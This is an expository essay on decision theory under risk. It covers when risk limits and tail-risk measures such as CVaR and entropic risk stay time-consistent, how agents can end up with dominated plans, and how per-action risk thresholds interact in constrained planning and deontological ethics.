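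### Foresight and commitment

A sophisticated agent predicts that if it went to B′, it would take the detour whatever the traffic and need 77 minutes on average. It therefore goes through B, which takes 72 minutes. This route isn't dominated, because it is faster than the flexible plan in normal traffic and avoids the 160-minute journey.

Suppose a driver at A offers to follow the flexible plan whatever the traffic, but will take half a minute longer than the agent would. This option has an expected time of 71.7 minutes and a risk of 128.3. It is within the limit and faster on average than going through B, so the sophisticated agent accepts. But the agent could have followed the flexible plan itself and arrived half a minute earlier in every case. It would accept any delay of less than 0.8 minutes.

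Like the REU agent in Hammond's tree, this agent pays to restrict its later choice, but it does so to make sure that it gambles, whereas the REU agent wanted to stop itself from gambling. If the traffic is busy, the driver goes straight on with a risk of 144.4, the kind of risk the agent would have refused at the junction.

A resolute agent follows the flexible plan without a driver, and its plan isn't dominated. In busy traffic, however, it knowingly accepts a risk of 143.9 when it could have had 125. Whether this is a fault depends on what the limit is for. The agent has kept to the limit if it applies to the journey as a whole, seen from A, but has broken it if it was meant to stop the agent from ever taking a route that looked too risky at the time.

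### Limits that stay met

Osogami and Morimura call a decision problem time-consistent if any plan that is optimal now remains optimal at every point it can lead to. They require this to hold in every possible tree and give one condition for the objective and one for the limit.

The objective must be "optimality-consistent". This means that it already ranks plan Z above plan Y if the agent knows it will judge Z at least as good as Y whatever it learns next, and better after some possible news. Expected value and entropic risk meet this condition, but variance and CVaR do not.

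A plan that is within the limit now must still be within it after any news. The entropic limit does not meet this requirement, because the flexible plan's risk can rise from 127.8 to 143.9.

Together, the two conditions ensure that a plan that is optimal now remains optimal after any piece of news. Suppose it did not. The plan would still be within the limit after the news, so the agent must prefer some other permitted continuation. The agent could then improve its plan now by planning to switch to that continuation if the news arrives. An optimality-consistent objective would rank the improved plan higher, so the original plan could not have been optimal.

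This argument also needs the improved plan to be within the limit now, an assumption the published theorem doesn't state. Suppose the agent's worst-case limit is 100 minutes today and 200 minutes tomorrow. Today it must choose a guaranteed 90 minutes over an even chance of 20 or 150. Tomorrow the gamble will be allowed, and the agent will prefer it because it averages 85. Every plan that meets today's limit also meets tomorrow's, but the agent still changes its mind. To rule this out, any plan that will be within the limit whatever the agent learns must also be within it now. Worst-case limits that don't change over time satisfy this condition, but CVaR limits can fail it, as *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) shows with an example.

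Osogami and Morimura also prove that their conditions are necessary to guarantee consistency in general. If a limit doesn't always stay met, combining it with some objective produces an inconsistent problem, and the same is true of combining an objective that isn't optimality-consistent with some limit. A designer who wants a limit that is safe with any objective therefore needs one that always stays met. However, a particular objective and limit may be consistent together without meeting both conditions, and an inconsistent pair may cause no trouble in a particular tree, as with the 150-minute limit in the journey.

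They also give an exact test for a particular pair of limit and objective. The test combines the two in one score. A plan that breaches the limit scores zero, and any other plan scores the amount by which its value exceeds some very bad level. The pair is time-consistent if and only if this score is optimality-consistent. At B′, always taking the detour scores the same as the flexible plan in normal traffic and higher in busy traffic, where the flexible plan scores zero. But at A the flexible plan scores higher, so this pair fails the test.

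A plan that meets a worst-case limit at the start still meets it at every later step, because new information can only rule out possible outcomes. If the agent knows at A that a journey can't take more than 130 minutes, that remains true at every later point. An agent with this limit would reject the flexible plan at the start, because it could take 160 minutes, and would go through B.

An agent that minimises expected time under a fixed worst-case limit never chooses a dominated plan. Any plan that dominated its own would have a worst case at least as good and a lower expected time, so the agent would have chosen that plan instead. But such a limit does not account for probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a 131-minute journey is enough to exclude a road. Ho and colleagues consider worst-case limits overly conservative for agents like the rover, which are always uncertain about their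 surroundings.

### Imposing the limit at every point

Osogami and Morimura propose a less severe fix. From the start, the agent considers only plans whose entropic risk is at most 130 at every point they can reach. This excludes the flexible plan, because it can lead to busy traffic at B′, where the risk is 143.9. It also excludes the plan to go straight on whatever the traffic. The best of the three remaining plans is to go through B.

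In this example, the repair raises the expected time from 71.2 to 72 minutes, but the agent never travels for more than 120 minutes, whereas the flexible plan has a 4 per cent chance of taking 160. The agent also turns down the driver if it would see the traffic at B′ from the passenger seat, as the driver's route would then have a risk of 144.4.

Ho and colleagues repair the rover's limit in a similar way. After every possible series of actions and observations, the expected damage so far plus the expected damage still to come must be within the original limit. They prove that if any plan meets this requirement, some optimal plan doesn't randomise, and that the best plan remains best at later points. In their experiments, the rewards were competitive with those under the original limit.

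However, the repaired limit depends on how much the agent will learn. Suppose the driver offers to let the agent sleep until they reach C. The agent will then never know that the traffic is busy, so it checks the limit only at A, where the risk is 128.3. The agent accepts because the expected time of 71.7 minutes is better than 72. Its plan is dominated again, because it could have stayed awake, followed the flexible plan itself and saved half a minute. The agent never wants to change its plan, so the problem is time-consistent, but this doesn't prevent a dominated choice.

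The rover has a similar reason to switch off its sensor. Without a reading, it is allowed to go through tunnel A because the expected damage is 5, but it is not allowed to after the sensor has indicated rocks. Like the REU agent that paid not to look at its ticket, it could be willing to give something up to avoid the reading.

We can remove this incentive by measuring risk at fixed times against a fixed stream of information, whether or not the agent has looked at it. The sleeping agent's plan would then breach the limit in busy traffic. A plan that beats another in every state would also have lower entropic risk at every check, so the limit could never exclude the better plan and allow the worse one. But the limit becomes stricter as the information becomes more detailed. If the information reveals the exact travel time before the agent arrives, the limit becomes a worst-case limit.

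This solution relies on a risk measure that respects dominance. Chow and Pavone give an example in which a limit on variance makes an agent incur losses deliberately. The agent has an even chance of paying 0 or 10 at the first step and can then pay 10 at the second, for a total of 10 or 20 and a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent pays 20 at the second step whenever the first was free, so that the total is always 20 and the variance is zero. It therefore pays an extra 10 half the time and never pays less.

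### Haviv's example

Engineers often describe problems like these as constrained Markov decision processes. At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which affects its reward and the probabilities of the next state. It maximises its expected reward while keeping some expected cost within a limit. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that the only optimal plan in such a problem may stop being optimal partway through.

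Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce the example with numbers. The agent may expect to spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states. From the start, it has an even chance of going to either of two places:

- In the first, it has no choices, earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states.
- In the second, called y, it chooses between action a, which earns $10 per step and leads to bad states at most 5 per cent of the time, and action b, which earns $20 per step and leads to them 10 per cent of the time.

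At the start, the agent calculates that if it plans to choose b, it will spend ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15 per cent of the time in bad states, which exceeds the limit. It therefore plans to choose a. But if it reaches y and checks the limit again, b leads to bad states only 10 per cent of the time, so the agent chooses b.

Reaching y is good news, and it makes the agent more lenient than it had planned to be, whereas bad news in the journey made the agent stricter. An agent that re-plans at y doesn't follow a dominated plan, since it earns more money, but it exceeds the risk limit it had at the start.

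A sophisticated agent can do worse. Suppose it can pay a fee at the start to remove action b. If it refuses, it will choose b at y, which puts its plan over the limit. Paying is the only way to stay within the limit, and the limit takes priority over reward, so the agent pays any fee it can afford. Refusing and then choosing a at y would have given it the same results without the fee. The traveller, by contrast, would accept a delay of at most 0.8 minutes to bind itself, because it had another permitted plan.

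Haviv recommended applying the limit to every possible course of events instead of to the average. But in this example that would rule out every plan, because the agent can't avoid the even chance of spending 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions affect. If the 12.5 per cent limit applies to the results of a and b but not to the place where the agent has no choices, b is the best action both at the start and at y. The agent is then consistent, but it expects to spend 15 per cent of its time in bad states, so it no longer keeps to the limit on the total.

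### Carrying the remaining limit forward

The agent can also keep the original limit and work out how much of it is left. The place without choices contributes ½ × 20 = 10 percentage points, which leaves 2.5 for y. Since the agent reaches y only half the time, the limit there is 5 per cent. That limit allows a and excludes b, so the agent keeps to its plan. Chong and colleagues recognise the objection, also made by critics of resolute choice, that the agent at y gives up $10 per step because of a place it can no longer reach.

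Chow and Pavone give a general method in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, which treats the remaining risk limit as part of the agent's current state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and sets a limit for each possible next state, so that meeting those limits guarantees meeting the current one. The method works backwards to find the lowest expected cost for each combination of state and limit.

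If the traveller goes to B′, for example, it can set a limit of 65 for normal traffic and 143.9 for busy traffic. Together these give a risk of 127.8 at A, which is within the limit of 130, and the best continuations have an expected time of 71.2 minutes. Dynamic programming works here because the remaining limit contains all the information the agent needs about the branches it didn't reach. However, the agent has to search over every way of dividing the limit between the next states, which can take a lot of computation.

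In the 2015 paper, Chow and Pavone give a formula for the remaining limit, which they call the "risk-to-go":

new limit = old limit + the plan's risk at the new point − the plan's risk at the old point.

The flexible plan starts 2.2 minutes below the limit, and the formula preserves this margin. In busy traffic the limit becomes 130 + 143.9 − 127.8 = 146.1, and in normal traffic it becomes 67.2. The agent may therefore go straight on in busy traffic, as it planned. It doesn't follow a dominated plan, and it has no reason to pay a driver. (Chow and Pavone prove their result for a class of measures that excludes entropic risk, but the formula works here too.)

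But the formula sets the later limits using the risk of the plan the agent has already chosen, so they always permit that plan and can't act as an independent check on it. In effect, the agent is resolute, and the formula expresses its resoluteness as a series of limits.

Chow and Pavone adapt an example from Chong and colleagues that shows how little protection this can provide. Someone has a 10 per cent chance of winning a lottery and wants to keep the chance of bankruptcy at or below 30 per cent.

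| Lottery result | Choice | Enjoyment | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win | Save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose | Squander | 20 | 40% |
| Lose | Save | 10 | 20% |

The best plan within the limit is to squander after a win and save after a loss, which gives an expected enjoyment of 14 and an overall chance of bankruptcy of 28 per cent. After a win, the formula gives a new limit of 30 + 100 − 28 = 102 per cent, which rules nothing out. The winner then goes bankrupt for certain, and the rule permits this because winning was unlikely. Chow and Pavone give saving in both cases as the solution, with an expected enjoyment of 12, but by their own figures squandering after a win and saving after a loss is permitted and better.

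It is therefore not enough that later limits make a plan time consistent. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, point out that time consistency depends on which risk measures the agent uses later. They construct later risk measures to fit a given plan, provided that no other plan is uniformly better.

Another solution is to replace the limit with a penalty. In their analysis of Haviv's problem, Chong and colleagues deduct a penalty from the reward for each unit of the limited quantity. The remaining limit changes from point to point, but the penalty rate stays the same. The traveller could similarly add a penalty proportional to exp(0.1X) to its travel time and minimise the expected total, which would mean maximising expected utility. With a low penalty rate, the traveller would follow the flexible plan to the end, and with a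 high one it would go through B. It would never take the dominated route or pay a driver so that it could sleep. However, a penalty doesn't guarantee any particular level of risk. On different roads, the same penalty rate could lead the traveller to accept an entropic risk well above 130 minutes.

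## Can an agent minimise tail risk consistently over time?

Instead of limiting risk, an agent can minimise tail risk, the size of its losses in the worst cases, which gives it a single objective and no limit to breach. But if it measures tail risk afresh each time it learns something, its ranking of two plans can still reverse, and the agent may pay to stop itself from changing its mind. Several methods prevent these reversals, but each changes either what the agent minimises or what its later choices depend on.

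### Value at risk and CVaR

Two measures of tail risk are common in finance and engineering, and both use a fixed worst fraction of cases, β. For an uncertain cost X, value at risk (VaR) is the lowest figure that the cost has at most a chance β of exceeding:

VaRᵦ(X) = min{x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ 1 − β}.

Suppose a repair bill has a 96 per cent chance of being $100, a 3 per cent chance of being $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of being $50,000. Its VaR at β = 5 per cent is $100, because only 4 per cent of bills are higher. It would still be $100 if the largest bill were $5 million. VaR can also rise when an agent spreads its risk. If two independent loans each have a 4 per cent chance of default, each has a VaR of zero. But the chance that at least one defaults is 7.84 per cent, so an agent that holds half of each loan has a positive VaR.

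Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the whole tail into account by averaging VaR over every level up to β:

CVaRᵦ(X) = (1/β) ∫ VaRₜ(X) dt, for t from 0 to β.

The worst 5 per cent of repair bills consists of the 1 per cent at $50,000, the 3 per cent at $1,000 and another 1 per cent at $100, so the CVaR is $10,620. With β = 1, CVaR is the expected cost, and as β approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. Feinberg and Ding (2026), in *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*, also give an equivalent formula:

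CVaRᵦ(X) = min over w of { w + (1/β) E[max(X − w, 0)] }.

We can think of w as a spending target. The agent adds 1/β times its average overspend to the target, and CVaR is the lowest total that any target gives.

### A ranking that reverses whatever the news

Suppose an agent minimises CVaR over the worst half of cases. It will learn which of two equally likely states it is in, then choose between options Y and Z. Y has two equally likely losses in each state.

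| | Cost in first state | Cost in second state | CVaR in first state | CVaR in second state | CVaR beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0 or 4 | 10 or 14 | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Z | 3 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 13 |

Beforehand, the agent prefers to plan on Y. Once it knows the state, it prefers Z, whichever state it is in.

At the start, the worst half of cases is the whole of the second state, where Y costs 12 on average and Z costs 13. Once the agent learns that it is in the second state, it considers only the worst half of the cases within that state, and in those Y always costs 14.

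A naive agent plans on Y and then switches to Z. This costs it 1 more on average, but the plan it ends up following isn't dominated, because Y can cost 14 and Z can't. A sophisticated agent predicts the switch. If someone offers to bind it to Y for a fee of 0.5, it pays, because its CVaR is then 12.5 instead of 13. It would pay any fee below 1. Its plan is statewise dominated, since it could have refused the offer and chosen Y without paying.

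The reversal also occurs with risk measures other than CVaR. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, by Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, adapts an example in which something moves up or down twice, and the agent pays 100 if the two moves differ. The agent knows only that the chance of moving up is either 0.4 or 0.6, the same both times, and it judges each option by the higher of the two possible expected costs. Before the first move, the expected cost is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 in either case, so the agent prefers the gamble to a certain cost of 50. After the first move, whichever way it went, the higher expected cost is 60, so the agent prefers the certain 50.

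Another weakness of CVaR is that it ignores everything outside the tail. In the Y and Z case, the agent could pay an extra 6 in the first state without changing its CVaR at the start. A plan that wastes money there has the same CVaR as one that doesn't, although the wasteful plan is stochastically dominated. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, note that giving some weight to the expected cost fixes this, because a weighted sum of CVaR and expected cost improves whenever the agent saves money in any state.

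But an investor who uses this mixture can still reverse an earlier plan. *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models* (Rudloff, Street and Valladão, 2014) describes an investor who starts with 1 unit of wealth and gives equal weight to average final wealth and the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases. In each of two periods, a risky asset doubles or halves in value at even odds, and a safe asset keeps its value. The best plan at the start is to split the money evenly in the first period, then put everything in the risky asset after a gain or the safe one after a loss.

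After a gain, the investor has 1.5 and could fall to 0.75 by taking the risk. That is no worse than what it would have after a loss, so at the start the risk doesn't seem to make the worst case any worse. But once the gain has happened, 0.75 is the worst outcome still possible, so the investor puts everything in the safe asset instead. Measured at the start, the original plan scores 1.031, the plan the investor follows scores 0.938, and staying in the safe asset throughout scores 1. A sophisticated investor would therefore pay up to 0.031 of its final wealth to be held to the original plan.

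### Fixing the plan or the target

The simplest fix is for the agent to choose the plan with the lowest CVaR at the start and keep to it, which is resolute choice again. In the Y and Z case it chooses Y, pays no fee and avoids the dominated plan. However, in the second state it accepts an even chance of paying 14 when it could have paid 13 for certain, although it is supposed to care about the worst half of cases.

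Shapiro and Pichler describe a way to turn the plan into an objective that the agent can keep. Using the formula with a target, the agent chooses the best target and plan together, then holds the target fixed. For Y, any target from 4 to 10 gives the CVaR of 12. Suppose the agent chooses 10 and from then on minimises its expected spending above 10. In the second state, Y exceeds the target by 4 half the time, an average of 2, while Z always exceeds it by 3, so the agent still prefers Y.

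With a fixed target, the agent maximises expected utility, using a utility function that is flat up to the target and falls steadily beyond it, so its plan remains optimal after any news. It needs a way to break ties, since it doesn't care how much it spends below the target.

Shapiro and Pichler object that the target depends on states the agent may already know did not happen. Critics of resolute choice make the same objection. If the second state had been certain from the start, the agent would have set a different target and chosen Z.

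When costs arrive over several steps, the agent also has to track its total cost so far. If its target is 10 and it has incurred 3, it has 7 left. Bäuerle and Ott developed the theory of this method in 2011, treating the running total as part of the agent's state. The agent works backwards to find the best action for every combination of position and remaining target, then chooses the best starting target. This gives the plan with the lowest CVaR, but the remaining target can be any number, so even a small problem can take a lot of computation to solve. The agent's choices also depend on its past costs, even when its future options are the same.

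### Composing one-step measures

A second repair, which Ruszczyński and Shapiro studied, changes the objective so that the agent can work backwards. At the last step, the agent finds the CVaR of the remaining cost in each state. It then treats those values as if they were certain costs and takes their CVaR one step earlier, and so on back to the start. This is an iterated, or nested, risk measure. With two steps it is

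ρ(X) = CVaRᵦ(CVaRᵦ(X | news)).

Y has values of 4 and 14 in the two states, so its worst half is 14. Z has values of 3 and 13, so its worst half is 13. The agent now prefers Z both beforehand and afterwards, so it has no reason to pay to bind itself. Shapiro and Pichler compare the iterated measure to the total price of insurance for someone who buys cover one period at a time.

An agent that is consistent in this way no longer minimises the average over the worst half of its total costs. The iterated measure takes the worst half at each step, so it values Y at its single worst outcome. With more steps, the difference between the two measures can become very large. Suppose an agent can accept or refuse a set of ten independent bets, each with an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10. Over the worst half of cases, the ten bets together gain about $13 on average. But the iterated measure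 counts only the losing side of each bet, so it values the set at a loss of $100, an outcome with a probability of about one in a thousand. In the portfolio example, Rudloff and colleagues find that an investor using the iterated version of the objective keeps everything in the safe asset throughout.

Managers who spoke to Iancu and colleagues also worried that such measures would be too conservative. However, iterating CVaR sometimes understates risk. Suppose that after heads an agent pays 6 for certain, and after tails it has a one-in-four chance of paying 10 and otherwise pays nothing. The ordinary CVaR over the worst half of cases is 7. The iterated measure gives 6 after heads and 5 after tails, and so 6 overall. It is lower because, after tails, it averages the payment of 10 with an equal share of cases in which the agent pays nothing.

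Iancu and colleagues show how to build consistent measures that bound the ordinary CVaR from above or below. Taking the worst case at the last step and CVaR before it gives an upper bound, which is 10 in the example just given. Taking the expected cost at either step gives a lower bound. An agent that must not understate its tail risk can therefore use the first construction, but it must then be even more cautious.

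The iterated measure also creates a new problem with dominance. Suppose the agent will see a coin toss and then the suit of a card, with nothing to decide in between. It must choose one of two bills now:

- The first costs 0 or 4 after heads and 10 or 14 after tails, depending on whether the card is red or black.
- The second costs 1, 5, 11 or 15, depending only on the suit.

The first bill has an iterated value of 14. The second has a CVaR of 13 whichever way the coin lands, so its iterated value is 13 and the agent chooses it. But the second bill has the same odds as the first with every cost raised by 1, so the first equiprobably dominates it. The agent pays 1 more to have the uncertainty resolved in one step instead of two.

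An agent using ordinary CVaR wouldn't make this mistake, because CVaR depends only on the probability of each total cost. Risk measures with this property are called law-invariant. If a measure gives different values to two prospects with the same probability of each total cost, an agent using it will pay a small enough fee for the one it favours, and will then have an equiprobably dominated prospect. So iterating CVaR protects the agent from changing its mind, but can lead it to make a dominated choice at the first step.

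### Adding a risk level to the state

A third repair keeps the original objective and lets the fraction β change as news arrives. A theorem by Pflug and Pichler shows how. The CVaR of a plan is a weighted average of its CVaRs in the states that might follow, each at its own level, with the weights chosen to make the result as bad as possible. If state s has probability pₛ and receives weight qₛ, its new level is

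βₛ = βqₛ/pₛ,

where no level may exceed 1 and the weights add up to 1.

For Y, the worst weighting puts everything on the second state. The level there rises from one half to ½ × 1/½ = 1, so the agent should minimise its expected cost, and Y's 12 beats Z's 13. The level in the first state falls to 0, but that state has no weight. The bad news that it is in the second state makes the agent less cautious, because its whole position now lies within the tail it was concerned about from the start. (Shapiro and Pichler remark that the decision maker accepts more risk after good news and less after bad, which is hard to square with their own formula.)

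A risk level is easier to compute with than a running total because it always lies between 0 and 1. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and three colleagues proposed a method that works backwards and finds the best action for each combination of state and risk level. Many later algorithms used it, and researchers generally believed it would find the best plan if the grid of risk levels was fine enough.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the dynamic programming method can get the best achievable CVaR wrong, however fine the grid. Their counterexample uses rewards, so a higher CVaR is better, and CVaR here is the average reward over the worst half of cases. An agent has an even chance of reaching either of two states. In one it receives 10. In the other it can take nothing, or take a gamble with a 60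 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 50. Its CVaR is 0 if it plans to take nothing and −14 if it plans to gamble. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

We can understand the error by imagining an opponent who picks the weights after seeing the agent's plan. If the plan is to take nothing, the opponent puts all the weight on the state with the choice, and the result is 0. If the plan is to gamble, the opponent puts 40 per cent of the weight there, and the result is −14. The method reverses the order, so the opponent picks the weights first and the agent responds. If the opponent put all the weight on the state with the choice, the agent would gamble, since the gamble averages 40. If the opponent put 40 per cent there, the agent would take nothing. The opponent does best with a weight of 60 per cent, which gives 4. But a real plan has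 to specify one action for that state, so the agent can't wait to see the weights before choosing.

The order doesn't matter when the agent only evaluates a fixed plan that ignores the risk level. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar method works for VaR, where choosing the action and choosing the levels are both maximisations, so they can be done in either order. Methods that keep a running total are unaffected too.

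Hau and colleagues give a second example, in which the method picks the wrong action. The agent again cares about the worst half of cases and has an even chance of reaching either of two states. One state pays 200, and the other offers three options.

| Option | Payoff | CVaR of the option alone | CVaR of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold bet | 600 (75%) or −600 (25%) | 0 | 0 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
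| Moderate bet | 400 or −100 (50% each) | −100 | 50 |

The moderate bet gives the best plan. But in the state with the options, considered by itself, declining to bet is at least as good as the moderate bet at risk levels up to one half, and the bold bet is better above that. The method therefore never picks the moderate bet. It picks declining to bet, for which the predicted CVaR is 100 but the actual CVaR is 0.

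This overconfidence can lead the agent to a dominated plan. Suppose that at the start it could instead have 50 in the state with the options and 250 in the other. This offer has a CVaR of 50, so the agent turns it down for a plan it values at 100. It then declines to bet and ends up with 0 or 200, which is 50 less than the offer would have given it in either state.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, use the same example to show that even a better algorithm of this kind couldn't find one policy that is optimal at every starting risk level. The best option depends on this level, which is the fraction of cases the agent cares about at the start. No bet is best below 0.375, the moderate bet from there to 0.6875, and the bold bet above that. If agents that start at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 each follow their best plan, they all have a risk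 level of exactly 0.5 when they reach the state with the options. A policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level must choose the same option for all three, but each needs a different one. Godbout and Durand recommend looking for a policy for one starting level, as the methods with a running total do.

Feinberg and Ding respond by defining a new objective, dynamically augmented CVaR, as the value that the calculation finds, and they give an algorithm that minimises it. In their account, ordinary CVaR assumes an opponent that may know the agent's future decisions, whereas the new measure assumes an opponent that plays its own best strategy. The new measure is consistent over time, but it can be lower than the ordinary CVaR of the agent's costs and is never higher. An agent that relies on it could therefore still underestimate the tail risk of its total costs.

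### When exponential utility stays consistent

Some measures need none of these repairs. Shapiro and Pichler report a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer about law-invariant measures that don't penalise diversification and that rise by 1 when every cost rises by 1. Under some technical conditions, iterating such a measure gives back the same measure only if it is the entropic risk measure from the journey example or one of that measure's two limits. These limits are the expected cost, as the parameter γ approaches 0, and the worst case, as γ grows without limit. CVaR is not in this family for any β strictly between 0 and 1.

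Minimising entropic risk means maximising expected utility with the exponential CARA function, so the agent's plans stay consistent and it can ignore costs it has already incurred. In the Y and Z case, the second state is the first with 10 added to each cost, so the agent has the same preference in both states and beforehand. It chooses Y if γ is below about 0.61 and Z if γ is above.

Discounting can break this consistency. Suppose γ = 0.7 and the agent counts a cost due next year at 80 per cent of its value. Next year it will choose between a certain cost of 3 and an even chance of 0 or 4. The gamble will then have an entropic risk of 3.09, so the agent will prefer the certain cost. But today the certain cost counts as 2.4 and the gamble as an even chance of 0 or 3.2, which has an entropic risk of 2.35. The agent therefore plans to gamble, but next year it will choose the certain cost.

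An agent with exponential utility changes its mind because discounting shrinks the stakes, and it is less cautious when stakes are small. With a discount factor d, it treats a risk t years away as if its risk aversion were γdᵗ instead of γ. As the date approaches, the stakes return to full size and it becomes more cautious again. A sophisticated agent would pay 0.04 today to commit itself to the gamble, although it could have kept the money and gambled anyway. This can't happen to a risk-neutral agent, because shrinking every cost by the same proportion doesn't change which option has the lower average cost.

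The agent can avoid the reversal by discounting every cost to the same fixed date. Next year it would use γ = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and take the gamble as planned. The agent is then maximising the expected utility of one discounted total, so it never chooses a dominated plan. But each year it becomes more willing to take the same risk, so two agents that started at different times may choose differently in the same situation.

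Alternatively, the agent can keep γ at 0.7 and work backwards, finding the entropic risk at each step and discounting the result. It then values next year's gamble at a cost of 0.8 × 3.09 = 2.48 today, prefers the certain cost both now and later, and treats the same situation the same way every year. But its valuation of a gamble depends on when it learns the result. If someone tossed the coin today and collected the payment next year, the agent would value the gamble at a cost of 2.35 instead of 2.48. It would therefore pay 0.1 to have the coin tossed early, even if it couldn't use the information, and would end up 0.1 worse off whichever way the coin landed.

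## What happens when a risk limit applies to each action separately?

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a series of actions. Suppose an agent may take any action that has at most a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it takes 100 independent actions, each exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

That total isn't necessarily a mistake, because the agent also collects 100 gains and may think they are worth the risk. But a limit on each action can lead the agent to take a larger total risk for a smaller total gain, which is much harder to defend.

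### Two loads instead of one

Suppose a haulage firm has to deliver a batch of explosives. It can send everything in one load, which earns 10 and has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. Or it can send two smaller loads, which earn 9 in total because of the extra fuel and each have an independent 0.9 per cent chance of exploding. Every explosion costs the firm 100. The firm allows at most a 1 per cent chance of an explosion per trip, and maximises its expected profit within that limit.

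| Plan | No explosion | One explosion | Two explosions | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One load | 10 (98.5%) | −90 (1.5%) | Impossible | 8.5 |
| Two loads | 9 (98.21%) | −91 (1.78%) | −191 (0.01%) | 7.2 |

The limit forbids the single load but permits each of the small ones, so the firm sends two small loads. Together they carry a 1.79 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 1.5 per cent for the single load, and they earn less. The single load equiprobably dominates the two small loads, and so stochastically dominates them. If an explosion were so bad that profit no longer mattered, the worst outcomes would tie, but the single load would still stochastically dominate.

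This depends on the two small risks being largely separate. If the same pothole would set off both loads, the two trips together have only a 0.9 per cent chance of an explosion, and splitting the batch makes the delivery safer. The two-load plan is dominated only if the chance that both loads explode is at most 0.3 per cent, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.5.

Statewise dominance is stricter because it requires that at least one of the small loads would explode whenever the single load would. This could be true if the danger came from faulty detonators, because a detonator that sets off the large load would also set off whichever small load contained it. But if the large load might explode because its weight damages a bridge, there is a case in which two trips would have been better.

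A limit on the whole delivery, checked once at the start, would never forbid the single load and allow the pair.

### What counts as one action?

If the firm's safety officer counts the same two trips as one delivery, the risk is 1.79 per cent and the limit forbids it. The verdict therefore depends on how one divides the firm's conduct into actions, and a sufficiently fine division can make almost any risk permissible. An operation with a 99 per cent chance of disaster is permitted if its risk is split equally among 459 independent steps, because each step then has just under a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster.

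Many activities have no obvious number of actions. In *Morality Under Risk*, a thesis on moral prohibitions and uncertainty, Lee-Stronach (2018) gives the example of a doctor who treats one patient for three conditions. We could describe this as three treatments or as a single course of drugs. A theory of what counts as one action might settle the number, but Lee-Stronach notes that adopting such a theory just to make the limit work would look ad hoc.

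Dividing up the possible outcomes causes a similar problem for rules that ignore very unlikely possibilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile and who ignore any possibility with a chance below 0.3 per cent. Each missile has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians, so he can't ignore the danger and isn't permitted to fire. If Doris's goes astray, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Each building has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being hit, so she ignores both possibilities and fires.

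If Doris's buildings held 101 and 102 people, her missile would do more harm than Boris's whenever it went astray, yet she would still be allowed to fire it and he wouldn't. An agent that could test either missile would therefore choose the more dangerous one.

Barrington's own proposal first excludes acts whose expected violations of duty are too serious, then maximises expected value among the rest. If every death counts equally, each of the original missiles has an expected toll of 0.4 deaths, so this rule treats the commanders alike. But even a rule that adds up each act's outcomes correctly must also specify which acts to assess together. If this one assessed launches separately, with a limit of 0.35 expected deaths, it would forbid either of the original launches but allow two launches at 0.3 each, which have a combined expected toll of 0.6.

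### Jackson and Smith's skiers

Moral philosophers encountered this problem because some of them believe in absolute prohibitions, which hold no matter how much good breaking them would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how such a prohibition could apply when we don't know whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The prohibition forbids killing anyone who isn't threatening others on purpose, and we can't be sure whether the skier means to cause the avalanche.

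If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance that he is innocent, we may never shoot. By the same reasoning, we may hardly do anything, because almost every act has some tiny chance of being wrong. If the prohibition applies only when we are certain that he is innocent, it almost never applies. The remaining possibility is a threshold. Suppose we may shoot if the chance that he is innocent is at most 10 per cent, and the chance for this skier is 8 per cent.

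Suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten a different group of ten people. Each skier has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Shooting either one is within the threshold, and it saves ten lives whatever we do about the other. But if we shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.92² ≈ 15.4 per cent, which is over the threshold. It seems we should shoot the first skier and should shoot the second, but must not shoot both.

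Patrick Hawley suggested that we first rule out every option whose risk exceeds the threshold, counting "shoot both" as an option, and then choose the best remaining one. We would shoot one skier and spare the other. This is consistent, but ten people die even though the case for saving them was just as strong as the case for saving those who live.

### Counting the risk to each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by asking who could object. If the prohibition rests on what individuals are entitled to object to, each skier can object only to his own risk of being killed while innocent. That risk is 8 per cent for each of them, whether we shoot one or both. Nobody faces the combined risk of 15.4 per cent, so we may shoot both.

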